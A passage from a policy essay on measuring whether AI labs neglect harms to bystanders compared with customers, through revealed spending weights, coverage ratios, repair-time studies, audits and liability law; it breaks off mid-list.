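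The harms also differ in ways that would affect how even an unbiased lab responds. A teenager's death is worse than an unpaid royalty and deserves a faster response. Blocking an image request takes days, whereas replacing a power supply takes months. A company also has less reason to change its product if it sincerely doubts that the product caused the harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, whereas nobody doubts that Grok made the pictures.

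Both cases with long delays involve xAI, whose slowness may reflect its management or its owner's opinions rather than who the victims were. The fairest comparisons are within one company, such as between Anthropic's customers and authors, or between OpenAI's users and the people whom users threaten, but these two comparisons give conflicting results. Separating the effect of who the victims were from the effect of which company responded would take a statistical comparison of many incidents, including ones that never became famous.

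## How the bias could be measured

The natural quantity to estimate in a statistical comparison is the weight a lab gives to harm to each group, as revealed by its spending. In principle, researchers can calculate this weight from what the last dollar of safety spending achieves.

### What the last dollar prevents

In the standard model, a company that gives each dollar of harm a weight w minimizes x + w·p(x)·H. It keeps spending until one more dollar of care is worth exactly a dollar to it, so at its own optimum

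w × (harm averted by the last dollar) = 1.

Suppose the last dollar a lab spends on protecting customers averts $2 of harm, while another dollar spent on protecting bystanders would avert $10. The weights are then 1/2 and 1/10, so harm to bystanders counts one fifth as much as harm to customers. Moving that dollar to bystanders would avert $8 more harm. If the lab knows this and doesn't move it, the lab is biased toward customers.

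The ratio is more reliable than the separate weights. A lab that is short of researchers may turn down any project worth less than $3 to it per dollar spent. Both weights would then be three times as high as calculated, but the ratio would still be one fifth. If a lab spends nothing on preventing a harm, the calculation gives only an upper limit on the weight. For example, if the first dollar would avert $50 of harm and the lab doesn't spend it, the weight is at most 1/50. Safeguards that protect several groups at once are harder to analyze. If a dollar averts $1 of harm to customers and $5 to bystanders, a single equation contains two unknown weights, so researchers also need to study a safeguard that helps the two groups in a different proportion.

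A lab's budget doesn't reveal the weights by itself. Take two harms of $100 million, one to customers and one to bystanders, each with a 10 percent chance of happening if the lab does nothing. The customer harm follows the accident curve used earlier. The bystander harm is easier to prevent, and every million dollars cuts its remaining chance by 98 percent. A lab that gives both harms full weight would make these choices:

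| | Harm to customers | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Share of the budget | 71% | 29% |
| Harm averted per dollar, on average | $3.90 | $10.60 |
| Harm averted by the last dollar | $1 | $1 |

Only the last row shows that the lab is unbiased. Judged by its budget alone, the lab appears to favor its customers. The average return makes it look even more biased, because a dollar spent on bystanders seems to do almost three times as much good as a dollar spent on customers.

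Researchers who study discrimination have run into both mistakes. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes *benchmark tests*, which compare decisions about different groups after adjusting for relevant differences, such as borrowers' credit scores. These tests mislead when the data leave out a difference that matters, as a budget leaves out how easy a harm is to prevent. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing outcomes instead. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be holding minority borrowers to a stricter standard. But *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that repayment rates can also differ because the two groups contain different mixes of safe and risky borrowers. Its analysis of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina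 found that comparing average outcomes can mislead in practice too.

Economists have used governments' decisions to infer the weight given to different people's welfare since the 1970s, when Christiansen studied tax policy this way. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) did the same for PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid cash to poor families. It estimated how much each kind of household would gain, then worked out what weights would explain whom the program chose. Equal weights would have ranked indigenous households much higher. This suggests that the program gave their gains less weight than other families' gains, which a count of the families served would not have shown.

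### Choosing a unit of harm

Comparing $2 of harm with $10 assumes someone has already put a price on injuries to different people. Economists often use willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million. Someone much poorer might be able to pay only $100, which implies a value of $1 million. By this measure, a lab that spent up to ten times as much to remove the same risk from the richer person would look fair.

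Healthy life-years avoid this problem because they count a year of good health equally, whoever loses it. They suit deaths, injuries and illnesses, but are little help with stolen savings or a humiliating fake photograph. They also give less weight to a death at 80 than to a death at 20, which some people would call another bias.

For losses of money, researchers can use distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when the person who loses it is poorer. One common rule makes the weight inversely proportional to income, so a $500 loss to someone who earns $25,000 counts as much as a $2,000 loss to someone who earns $100,000. Surveys can show what weights the public would accept. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), a British study, compares two policies with the same cost. One moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 on a scale, and the other moves 1,500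 people from level 8 to level 9. Respondents' median weights were 100 for an improvement at level 2 and 50 for one at level 8, so the first policy scores higher, 100,000 to 75,000, although it helps fewer people. Respondents with household incomes of £60,000 or more were slightly more averse to inequality than those with less than £20,000, so these weights don't simply reflect poor people's self-interest.

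The unit of harm can change the conclusion about a lab. If the bystanders in the first example are poorer than the customers and each dollar they lose counts double, another dollar spent on them would avert $20 of weighted harm. Their relative weight then falls from one fifth to one tenth. Researchers should therefore choose the unit before they see any results, and also report the results under at least one other unit.

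### Six designs

Labs don't publish what their last dollar prevents, so outsiders have to approach the weights indirectly.

| Design | What it compares | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | A group's share of tests or commitments with its share of harm | Published tests and promises, incident databases |
| Time to fix | How long equally serious flaws stay open | Dates of reports and fixes, including flaws that nobody fixed |
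| Paired reports | Responses to matched reports that describe different victims | Reports that researchers send to labs |
| Choice experiment | Projects that lab staff would fund | Staff who agree to take part |
| Before and after a law | Changes in a harm that the law covers and one that it doesn't | Several years of records on both |
| Failure rates | How often a safeguard fails different groups | Access to the model |

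### Coverage ratios

A coverage ratio divides a group's share of a lab's tests or commitments by its share of documented harm. If bystanders suffer 60 percent of the harm but only 15 percent of the tests concern them, their ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the tests are proportional to the harm.

The closest existing model for this measurement is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which studied what companies tell investors rather than what they test. It checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the companies involved named that type of risk in their securities filings, either before the incident or in the next filing after it. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the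 chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

The filings missed 41 percent of the incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53 percent of those that harmed groups and 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole. They missed half of all incidents, so the coverage ratios are roughly 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Companies gave advance warning of 1 percent of the harms to democracy, public information or the distribution of power, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance.

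The main flaw of a coverage ratio is its denominator, because nobody knows how much harm each group suffers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. Disadvantages at each filter multiply, so if one group's harms pass each filter 80 percent of the time and another's 50 percent, the database ends up with 26 percent of the first group's harms and less than 2 percent of the second's. A viral chatbot reply to an American user will probably get through, while harm from a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postal codes probably won't if it happens in a country where few people speak English.

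Under-reporting therefore makes a biased lab look fair. Suppose a group suffers half of all harm but supplies a fifth of the recorded incidents, and a lab devotes a fifth of its tests to that group. The measured ratio is 1, but the true ratio is 0.4. Slow harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children that included no accounts from children themselves, warns that news and legal records favor sudden, alarming events over gradual ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

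Counting incidents also understates dispersed harms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, gives each event one record regardless of how many people it hurt. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases, because some, including one based on OpenAI's own estimate, summarized many conversations.

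Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing incidents could affect the gap in coverage. Suppose the databases omit a tenth of all incidents, and companies' filings covered anywhere from none to all of those. The true coverage would then be between 20 and 30 percent for harms to society and between 53 and 63 percent for harms to individuals or organizations, so a gap would remain. If the databases omit half of all incidents, the ranges widen to 11 to 61 percent and 30 to 80 percent, which overlap, so the gap might not exist. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed.

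A cleverer correction uses duplicate reports. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, wanted to know whether some New York neighborhoods had fewer fallen trees or just fewer people who reported them. The first report of a fallen tree proves that the tree is there. The number of further reports before an inspector arrives then shows how readily people in that area report things. If M is the number of further reports and t is the time between the first report and the inspection, the reporting rate is

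λ = (sum of M) / (sum of t),

and the average delay before the first report is 1/λ. Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

The same idea could correct a count of AI incidents. If one group reports a flaw at a rate of 0.05 a day and the flaw lasts 30 days, the chance that anyone in the group reports it is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent. If a second group reports at a third of that rate, the chance is 39 percent, so researchers would double the second group's count relative to the first's. The method assumes that people report independently, which isn't true when one news story prompts many complaints. It also can't account for harms that nobody connects to AI, so it would miss most victims of voice cloning.

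### Time to fix

A second design asks how long flaws stay open after a lab learns of them. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use even of flaws that are still open when the study ends, since each of them lasted at least that long. A simple model for a lab would be

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β·B + γ·S + δ·D).

Here h(t) is the chance that a flaw still open on day t gets fixed that day, and h₀(t) is that chance for a typical customer flaw. B is 1 if the flaw harms bystanders and 0 if it harms customers. S measures how severe the flaw is, and D measures how hard it is to fix. If exp(β) is 0.5, a bystander flaw is half as likely to get fixed on a given day as a customer flaw that is equally severe and equally hard to fix.

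Studies of how quickly software vendors fix security flaws offer a template for measuring this bias. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) reported that vendors were quicker to fix flaws that exposed or corrupted data than flaws that made a system unavailable. A study of AI labs would also have to record whether the victims were customers or bystanders, which neither of these studies did.

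Leaving out unfixed flaws can reverse the result. Suppose a lab fixes 90 percent of the flaws that harm customers, in 40 days on average, but only the easiest 10 percent of those that harm bystanders, in 20 days. A study of only the fixed flaws would make the lab look faster at protecting bystanders. Public data on software flaws have this gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares repair times for flaws at the same vendor reported in the same month, but covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI and software flaws, shows how many flaws such data can omit. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from a program with a 120-day deadline, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But when people sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the reported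 flaws.

Severity is also hard to adjust for. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, but *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found no such pattern in the Linux operating system. If official severity scores don't match what engineers consider serious, adjusting for them won't make two flaws comparable. Outside experts could rate each injury and each repair separately, using descriptions that don't reveal who the victim was.

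This design can also test the attention view. *Analyzing Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior in the Age of Social Media* (Syed, 2017) proposed a similar model for publicity about software flaws. As in the disaster study, big news stories could supply the chance variation in publicity, but they have to be unrelated to the flaws. A rival's product launch would not qualify because it would distract the lab's engineers as well as journalists, and an election would not qualify because it would change the number of political deepfakes.

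The difficulty is sample size. The effect on disaster relief was a fall from about 20 to 17 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 2,600 incidents from busy weeks and as many from quiet ones. Allmendinger and colleagues found only 9,001 AI incidents of every kind, at all companies, in more than ten years.

### Paired reports

To control for other differences between flaws, researchers could send AI labs reports of equally severe flaws that differ only in who is harmed. Researchers who study hiring use the same method when they send employers matching applications under different names.

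Suppose a lab fixes 60 percent of flaws within 30 days when the victim is a customer and 40 percent when the victim is a bystander. The number of reports needed in each group is

n = [1.96·√(2·0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.6·0.4 + 0.4·0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large, 55 against 45 percent, would require about 390 per group, so this design can find only large biases.

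Researchers would need about 194 separate flaws and would choose at random whether each report describes harm to a customer or to a bystander. They couldn't send one lab the same flaw twice, because a single repair would count for both reports. The safest candidates are flaws that can hurt either group. For example, if an AI agent leaks the contents of an inbox, one report could truthfully describe the harm to the account's owner, and another, about a similar leak, could truthfully describe the harm to people who had written to the owner.

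Labs might reject many of these reports before anyone judged their severity. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36 percent of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting flaws. All nine policies that addressed unauthorized data access accepted reports of it. Policies accepted reports of harmful output in only 10 of 22 mentions, attempts to talk a model out of its rules in 3 of 11, and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Companies justified exclusions with reasons such as a lack of measurable security impact. A rule that sends data leaks to engineers and harmful output to a general inbox may itself disadvantage bystanders, so researchers should record rejections as results.

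In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that they required from 4 to 20 fields and that only three allowed anonymous reports. They built a standard form that can send one report to several developers, which would make it easier to keep paired reports identical except for the victim.

Consent is a harder problem. University of Minnesota researchers once slipped harmful changes into proposed improvements to Linux to see whether the volunteers who maintain it would notice. Help Net Security's *University of Minnesota researchers fail to understand consent* called this an abuse of the community's trust. The usual defense of testing without consent is that people behave differently when they know about a test. Maier (2021), in a reply on a security mailing list, suggested that willing maintainers could have agreed in advance, and that the researchers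 could have lodged the sabotaged code in a time-locked record that would open after a set period. A lab's leadership could likewise consent to a year of test reports without telling the staff who sort reports which ones are tests.

Some researchers have used invented people instead. *Let My Data Go* (2026) tested whether data brokers honor deletion requests by contacting each broker under two fictitious identities, after checking that neither matched a real person. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that false identities can create legal risk. It also describes an earlier study that sent requests under aliases and told the organizations about the research afterward.

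The risk of harming real victims limits the design more than the law does. A fictitious complaint takes up time that staff could have spent on a genuine one. If a flaw is already hurting people, researchers can't ethically leave half of the victims out of a report for 30 days to see what happens. They would have to restrict the experiment to flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, which excludes the most serious cases, and reveal everything immediately if anyone was hurt.

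### Choices by lab staff

In a choice experiment, staff pick between imaginary projects. One might prevent 100 injuries to customers and the other 300 equally severe injuries to bystanders, at the same cost. By varying the numbers over many questions, researchers can find where staff have no preference. If that happens at 100 customers and 500 bystanders, staff give an injury to a bystander one fifth the weight of an injury to a customer.

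A great advantage of hypothetical cases is that researchers can control which motives apply. They can state that nobody will sue, that no journalist will find out or that the victims are poor, and change one of these facts at a time. This could separate φ, the share of the harm's cost that the lab would bear, from α, the weight that staff add because they care, more cleanly than any record of a lab's actual spending could.

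The main flaw in surveying lab staff is that people may not do what they say. Few employees will say that a stranger's injury matters less than a customer's. Surveys can make the comparison less obvious by showing each person only one type of victim, or give the answers real consequences by letting staff allocate an actual budget. Junior researchers also don't set a lab's priorities. If their answers gave equal weight to everyone but the lab's spending did not, the bias would probably lie in the lab's budgets and incentives rather than in staff attitudes.

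### Before and after a law

When a law makes a lab pay for one harm but not for a similar one, researchers can compare how the lab's treatment of each changes. Suppose that before the law, a lab fixed 40 percent of the flaws that could cause each harm. Afterward, it fixes 65 percent of the flaws that the law covers and 50 percent of the others. The 10-point rise in the others might have happened in both groups without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 15 percentage points.

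This tests the payment view directly, and a positive result would have some precedent, since Temizkan and colleagues found that vendors fixed flaws faster under legislative pressure. But the estimate will be too high if the lab takes engineers away from the uncovered harm. Without the law, the lab might have fixed 55 percent of both kinds. The law would then have added 10 points for the covered harm and taken 5 from the uncovered one, and the full 15-point difference would be counted as a benefit.

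Timing is the main flaw. Legislators tend to act on a harm when it is in the news, labs may act before the law takes effect, and several rules can take effect at about the same time. Allmendinger and colleagues studied incidents involving a set of risks that includes discrimination, privacy and unsafe use. Companies' filings missed 76 percent of these incidents before 2024 and 30 percent afterward. But within about two years, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union began to apply its law on large online platforms, the US president signed an order on AI and the EU's AI Act entered into force. The data could not isolate the effect of any one of these events.

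New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would be a weak test of whether laws change the labs' priorities. It covers catastrophic harms at the largest developers and leaves out discrimination, so the two could be compared, but California already has a similar law and the labs were concentrating on catastrophes before either state acted. A law that covered a harm the labs had neglected would be a better test.

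### Failure rates across groups

The last design measures protection instead of effort. Researchers write the same harmless messages in two dialects and count how often a filter blocks each version. They can also write the same dangerous requests in common and rare languages and count how many get through. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of messages in standard English and 3 percent in African American English, about 770 messages in each dialect would be enough to detect the difference. Writing that many messages costs almost nothing, unlike collecting 194 unfixed flaws.

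The method can also cover some bystanders. Researchers could ask a model to help deceive or harass someone and vary only the target, for example between a well-known executive and an unnamed tenant. If the model refused less often when the target was the tenant, its safeguards would be protecting people unequally.

Unequal failure rates don't prove that a lab gives a group less weight. The same rule can produce different error rates when groups write differently, and the lab may not know about the gap. How the lab responds once it knows is better evidence, especially if outsiders can estimate what a fix would cost.

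### What labs would have to disclose

To calculate revealed weights directly, researchers would need to know how much a lab spends on preventing each type of harm and estimate how much more harm a little extra spending would prevent. A lab could make that estimate by experiment, for example by randomly assigning an extra 100 hours of red-teaming to one type of harm or another, counting the serious failures each team found and fixed, and estimating how much harm those failures would have caused.

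A lab would have to publish dates so that others could measure how long it takes to fix problems. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework that uses nine dates for a software flaw, including when someone discovered it, when the vendor heard about it and when users installed the repair. Vendors seldom publish these dates, so the framework's creators tested it on flaws whose dates they knew at first hand. A lab would also need to record who bore each harm and include the reports it rejected.

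Counts of harm are hard to interpret without figures on use. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a rising number of incidents may mean that people report more, that more people use AI or that each use has become more dangerous. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* identifies a further need for data on near misses, which are failures that someone caught in time. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, but AI companies have no common equivalent. Even developers cannot get some information. One nonprofit developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers refuse to reveal the zip codes of their data centers, which are needed to work out the emissions and identify the neighbors.

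Any published measure would also tempt labs to improve the number instead of the protection. A lab could raise a coverage ratio most easily by adding dozens of trivial tests that mention bystanders. It could shorten its time to fix by declaring difficult reports out of scope, or by blocking the exact request in a report without fixing the underlying fault. It could lower a failure rate by training its model on the published test messages. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in cybersecurity. After American regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks regardless of their real exposure, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting later breaches.

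A coverage ratio can make a careful lab look worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a company's own misuse figures rise when it invests more in detection. A lab that searched hard for scammers would document more harm to bystanders and so lower its ratio, while a lab that never looked would seem to have little harm to cover. An outside body would therefore have to define the categories, inspect a random sample of closed reports and keep some of the test messages secret.

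### What researchers could do now

Failure rates are the most feasible measure today, because researchers can test for them without a lab's consent. Researchers can also calculate coverage ratios from public documents and databases, but should present them as ranges that allow for missing incidents. Choice experiments and paired reports need a lab's consent, and a reliable study of repair times would normally need the lab's records.

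Outsiders could get around that last problem for some flaws by repeating the failure-rate tests each month, sending the same secret set of messages to every major model, and telling each lab about the gaps they found. They would then know the day the lab learned of a gap and, to within a month, when it closed. After a few years they would know how long hundreds of gaps affecting different groups took to close, and which ones never did.

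## What liability corrects and what it leaves out

Liability law can correct a lab's neglect of other people's injuries directly, because it turns part of the victims' loss into a cost to the lab. How far it raises φ, the share of a harm's cost that the lab expects to bear, depends on what happens between the injury and the payment. Suppose that a fraction c of the harm leads to claims, a fraction s of those claims succeeds, and courts award a fraction d of the loss in each successful case. If the lab can afford to pay, liability alone then gives

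φ = c · s · d.

If 60 percent of victims claim, half of those claimants win, and courts award the winners 80 percent of their losses, φ is 0.24. Because φ is the product of these fractions, it is close to zero if any one of them is.

Liability falls short for different reasons depending on the victim. Business customers' contracts often limit damages. Consumers with small losses seldom claim. Victims of a voice-cloning scam would usually lose in court for lack of proof, and an injured person with low earnings may win but receive little. Some harms never become claims at all. *The limits of liability*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), gives the examples of misinformation and election interference, which hurt the public as a whole.

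### The claims gap

Suppose a flaw in a lab's shopping agent costs 20,000 users $250 each, or $5 million in all. Few people will spend days pursuing $250. If 1 percent of the users claim and all of them win, the lab pays 200 people a total of $50,000. The claims gap, the harm for which nobody claims compensation, is $4.95 million, and φ is 0.01. A $200,000 safeguard that would have prevented the entire loss would have cost the lab four times what it saved in payouts.

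A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/c, which is 100 here. Each of the 200 claimants would receive $25,000, and the lab would pay the full $5 million. But a $25,000 award for a $250 loss would attract more claimants. If 5 percent of the victims came forward, the lab would pay $25 million, five times the harm. To set the correct multiplier m, a court would have to guess c(m), the share of victims who claim when they expect to receive m times their loss, and choose m so that m · c(m) = 1.

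A single multiplier also preserves any bias between groups. Suppose 1.5 percent of victims in one half of the 20,000 file claims, and 0.5 percent in the other half do. If the court multiplies everyone's damages by 100, the lab pays 150 percent of the first group's losses and 50 percent of the second's. The total is right, but the lab still has three times as much reason to protect the first group. The court would need multipliers of about 67 for the first group and 200 for the second to weight their losses equally.

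American courts could rarely go that high. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish, should seldom exceed nine times the victim's loss, though it left room for exceptions when the loss is small or hard to detect. With punitive damages at nine times the loss, the lab in the example would pay $500,000, which is a tenth of the harm but enough to make the $200,000 safeguard worth buying.

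A class action closes the gap differently, by letting a few victims sue on behalf of all 20,000. If the lab loses, it owes $5 million even if most of the victims never hear about the case. The lawyers may take a quarter or more of the money, which hurts the victims but doesn't weaken the deterrent. However, some settlements pay only people who send in a form and return the rest to the company, which reopens the claims gap. Courts also allow a class action for damages only if the victims' cases have enough in common. A flaw that overcharged everyone in the same way would probably qualify, but a chatbot that gave each user different bad medical advice might not.

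### Arbitration and proof of causation

Many companies' terms of service require customers to settle disputes individually before a private arbitrator and to give up class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011, in a case about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Under a clause like that, each of the 20,000 users would have to pursue the $250 alone. OpenAI has included such a clause in its terms for American consumers.

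Such clauses can backfire. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 of its couriers, which meant more than $9 million in fees before an arbitrator had decided any claim. But someone first has to recruit thousands of claimants, and companies have since rewritten their terms to slow such campaigns.

Bystanders have signed no agreement with the lab, so they can usually sue, but they have difficulty proving causation. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and how, but no such records exist when it publishes the model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that this gives labs a reason to choose the downloadable release, which is riskier, because victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to show which model the attacker used.

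In a negligence case, a victim who has identified the model must also prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. If a lab skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the lab would then have fixed it or held the model back. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about this, because they have often relaxed the rules of proof when a whole category of deserving victims would otherwise lose.

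The best-known example concerns DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women and that harmed their daughters decades later. The daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's highest court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Applied to voice cloning, this rule would raise φ from almost nothing to roughly a lab's market share. A lab with a quarter of the market would pay a quarter of all the losses, so preventing $1 million of fraud with its own model would save it $250,000. But every maker's DES was equally dangerous, whereas some voice models have much better safeguards than others, so a careful lab would pay for fraud that its less careful rivals failed to prevent.

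### Who claims after a medical injury

Medicine offers the best evidence on how many injured people claim, because researchers can find injuries in hospital records whether or not the patient complained. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the records of about 31,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims. Negligent care had injured 280 of these patients, and 8 of them claimed. After adjusting the sample to represent the whole state, the estimated share of negligently injured patients who claimed was 1.5 percent.

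*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) found much the same in two states with far fewer lawsuits. Reviewers examined 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and judged that negligence had injured 161 patients. Only 4 of them filed malpractice claims. Another 14 patients filed claims although the reviewers found no negligence.

These numbers suggest that liability deters negligence, but only weakly. About 1 in 40 negligently injured patients filed a claim, compared with about 1 in 1,000 other patients, so a careful doctor still faced fewer claims. The reviewers may have missed negligence that never reached the hospital record. If so, some of the 14 claims had merit, and an even smaller share of negligently injured patients filed claims.

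Evidence on whether poor patients claim less is mixed. Studdert and colleagues compared 109 patients in Colorado who were injured by negligence but did not claim with 256 patients who did claim. The odds of being in the group that did not claim were 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as for privately insured patients. They were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for patients aged 18 to 44. The odds were also twice as high for patients with low incomes, but that estimate wasn't statistically significant and relied on a crude measure of income, which the researchers inferred from each patient's age and zip code.

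In *Do the poor sue more?* (1993), Burstin and colleagues compared New York patients with injuries of similar severity. Poor patients' odds of filing a claim were about 20 percent of other patients' odds, and race and sex made no independent difference. But the sample included only 51 claimants, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 80 percent. In *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, Sloan and Hsieh studied birth injuries in Florida and found that family income had no effect. Families were much more likely to claim if the injury was serious or if medical reviewers thought the doctor had been negligent.

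Outside medicine, the pattern may reverse. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) reports that poor people claim more often than others, and that Black and Hispanic people claim more often than whites with the same income. The differences are mostly in small claims, and higher accident rates explain part of them. Helland and Klerman also note that injury lawyers advertise on buses, often in Spanish, which suggests they want these clients.

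Differences in the cost of bringing a case may reconcile these findings. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they take a case only if that share is likely to exceed their costs. A minor injury claim can be cheap to settle, but a malpractice case needs costly expert witnesses. Shepherd (2014) surveyed malpractice lawyers nationally and found that they turn down many legitimate cases because the likely award wouldn't cover the cost. Since awards depend heavily on lost earnings, the clients they turn down tend to be people who earn little, such as retirees. Lawsuits over AI also need costly experts, so they probably resemble malpractice cases more than minor injury claims. If so, retirees with ample savings would be at a disadvantage, as would the poor.

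### Victims who are cheaper to injure

Even when every victim sues and wins, courts can award different damages for equal injuries. Courts try to put victims back where they would have been without the accident, so they replace the income victims would have earned. For a child, who has no earnings record, they often estimate that income from statistical tables. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, economists testifying in American courts may give the jury a starting point based on government tables of wages, life expectancy and length of working life. All three kinds of table often separate men from women, and some also separate people by race.

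Avraham (2015), in *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?*, uses a hypothetical private school bus company to show how race- and sex-based earnings tables affect incentives. The company serves boys' schools in white neighborhoods and girls' schools in Black neighborhoods, and some of its buses are safer than others. Suppose the tables predict 40 years of work at $40,000 for a white boy and 36 years at $30,000 for a Black girl. Without discounting, a court would award $1.6 million for the boy's lost earnings and $1.08 million for the girl's. If a safer bus prevents one death wherever it runs, the company saves $520,000 more by sending it to the boys, so even an unprejudiced manager has a financial reason to do so.

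Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, argue that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, perpetuates inequality and encourages companies to shift risk onto women and minorities. Conventional economic analysis treats this shifting as efficient because it reduces total losses as courts measure them, which assumes that lost income is the right measure of harm.

There is less evidence of how much race affects actual awards. Avraham cites a study of 9,000 jury trials in the Chicago area between 1959 and 1979, in which Black plaintiffs received about three-quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs. Those trials are old, and experiments with mock juries have given mixed results. There is even less evidence that companies shift risk in response to the tables.

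Some American courts and legislatures have restricted the tables. In 2008 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to use a shorter life expectancy for a Black man paralyzed in a ferry crash. In 2015 he rejected the argument that a Hispanic child with lead poisoning would have been unlikely to earn an advanced degree. Since 2020, California law has forbidden courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of a victim's race, ethnicity or gender. But many other states still permit the tables. Avraham surveyed state statutes and standard jury instructions and found that most of those that recommended a table recommended one that separated people by race or sex. European courts do not use race-based tables.

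Banning the tables removes only part of the inequality. Hylton (2015), in *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, points out that social and economic status is much harder to exclude. A court barred from considering a child's race can still consider the parents' education and income. Israeli courts have predicted lower future earnings for Arabs, Jews of Middle Eastern descent and women than for otherwise similar Jewish men of European descent, even when the victims had the same occupation and earnings before the accident. Many American states cap damages for pain and suffering, so lost earnings make up more of the award.

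A lab decides which errors to fix first. A mistake in a medical model used mainly by retirees would cost it less in damages for lost earnings than an equally deadly mistake in a model for company executives.

### Remedies and whom they help

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI should face strict liability, which American courts already apply to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers because these activities endanger others even when people take care. This rule would help a bystander who can trace an injury to a lab but can't prove negligence. It wouldn't help someone who can't identify the lab, or make a $250 claim worth bringing.

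Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will apply strict liability to AI if they consider the technology socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that stays within negligence law. If a model does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or encourages a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behavior alone. The victim would then not need an expert from among the few people who understand these systems, many of whom have worked for the labs or depend on them for access.

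Even under strict liability, courts can't collect more than a lab owns. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore proposes making labs pay for uninsurable catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In a simplified example, releasing a model carries a 10 percent chance of an accident for which the lab can pay and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a related catastrophe that would leave $1 trillion in damages uncollected. The expected uncollected damages are $10 million. A court would divide this by 10 percent and add the result, $100 million, to the damages if the smaller accident happened. On average, the lab would then pay for both dangers.

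Future victims would benefit because the lab would have reason to be careful, though the money would go to whoever suffered the smaller accident. The scheme has several weaknesses:

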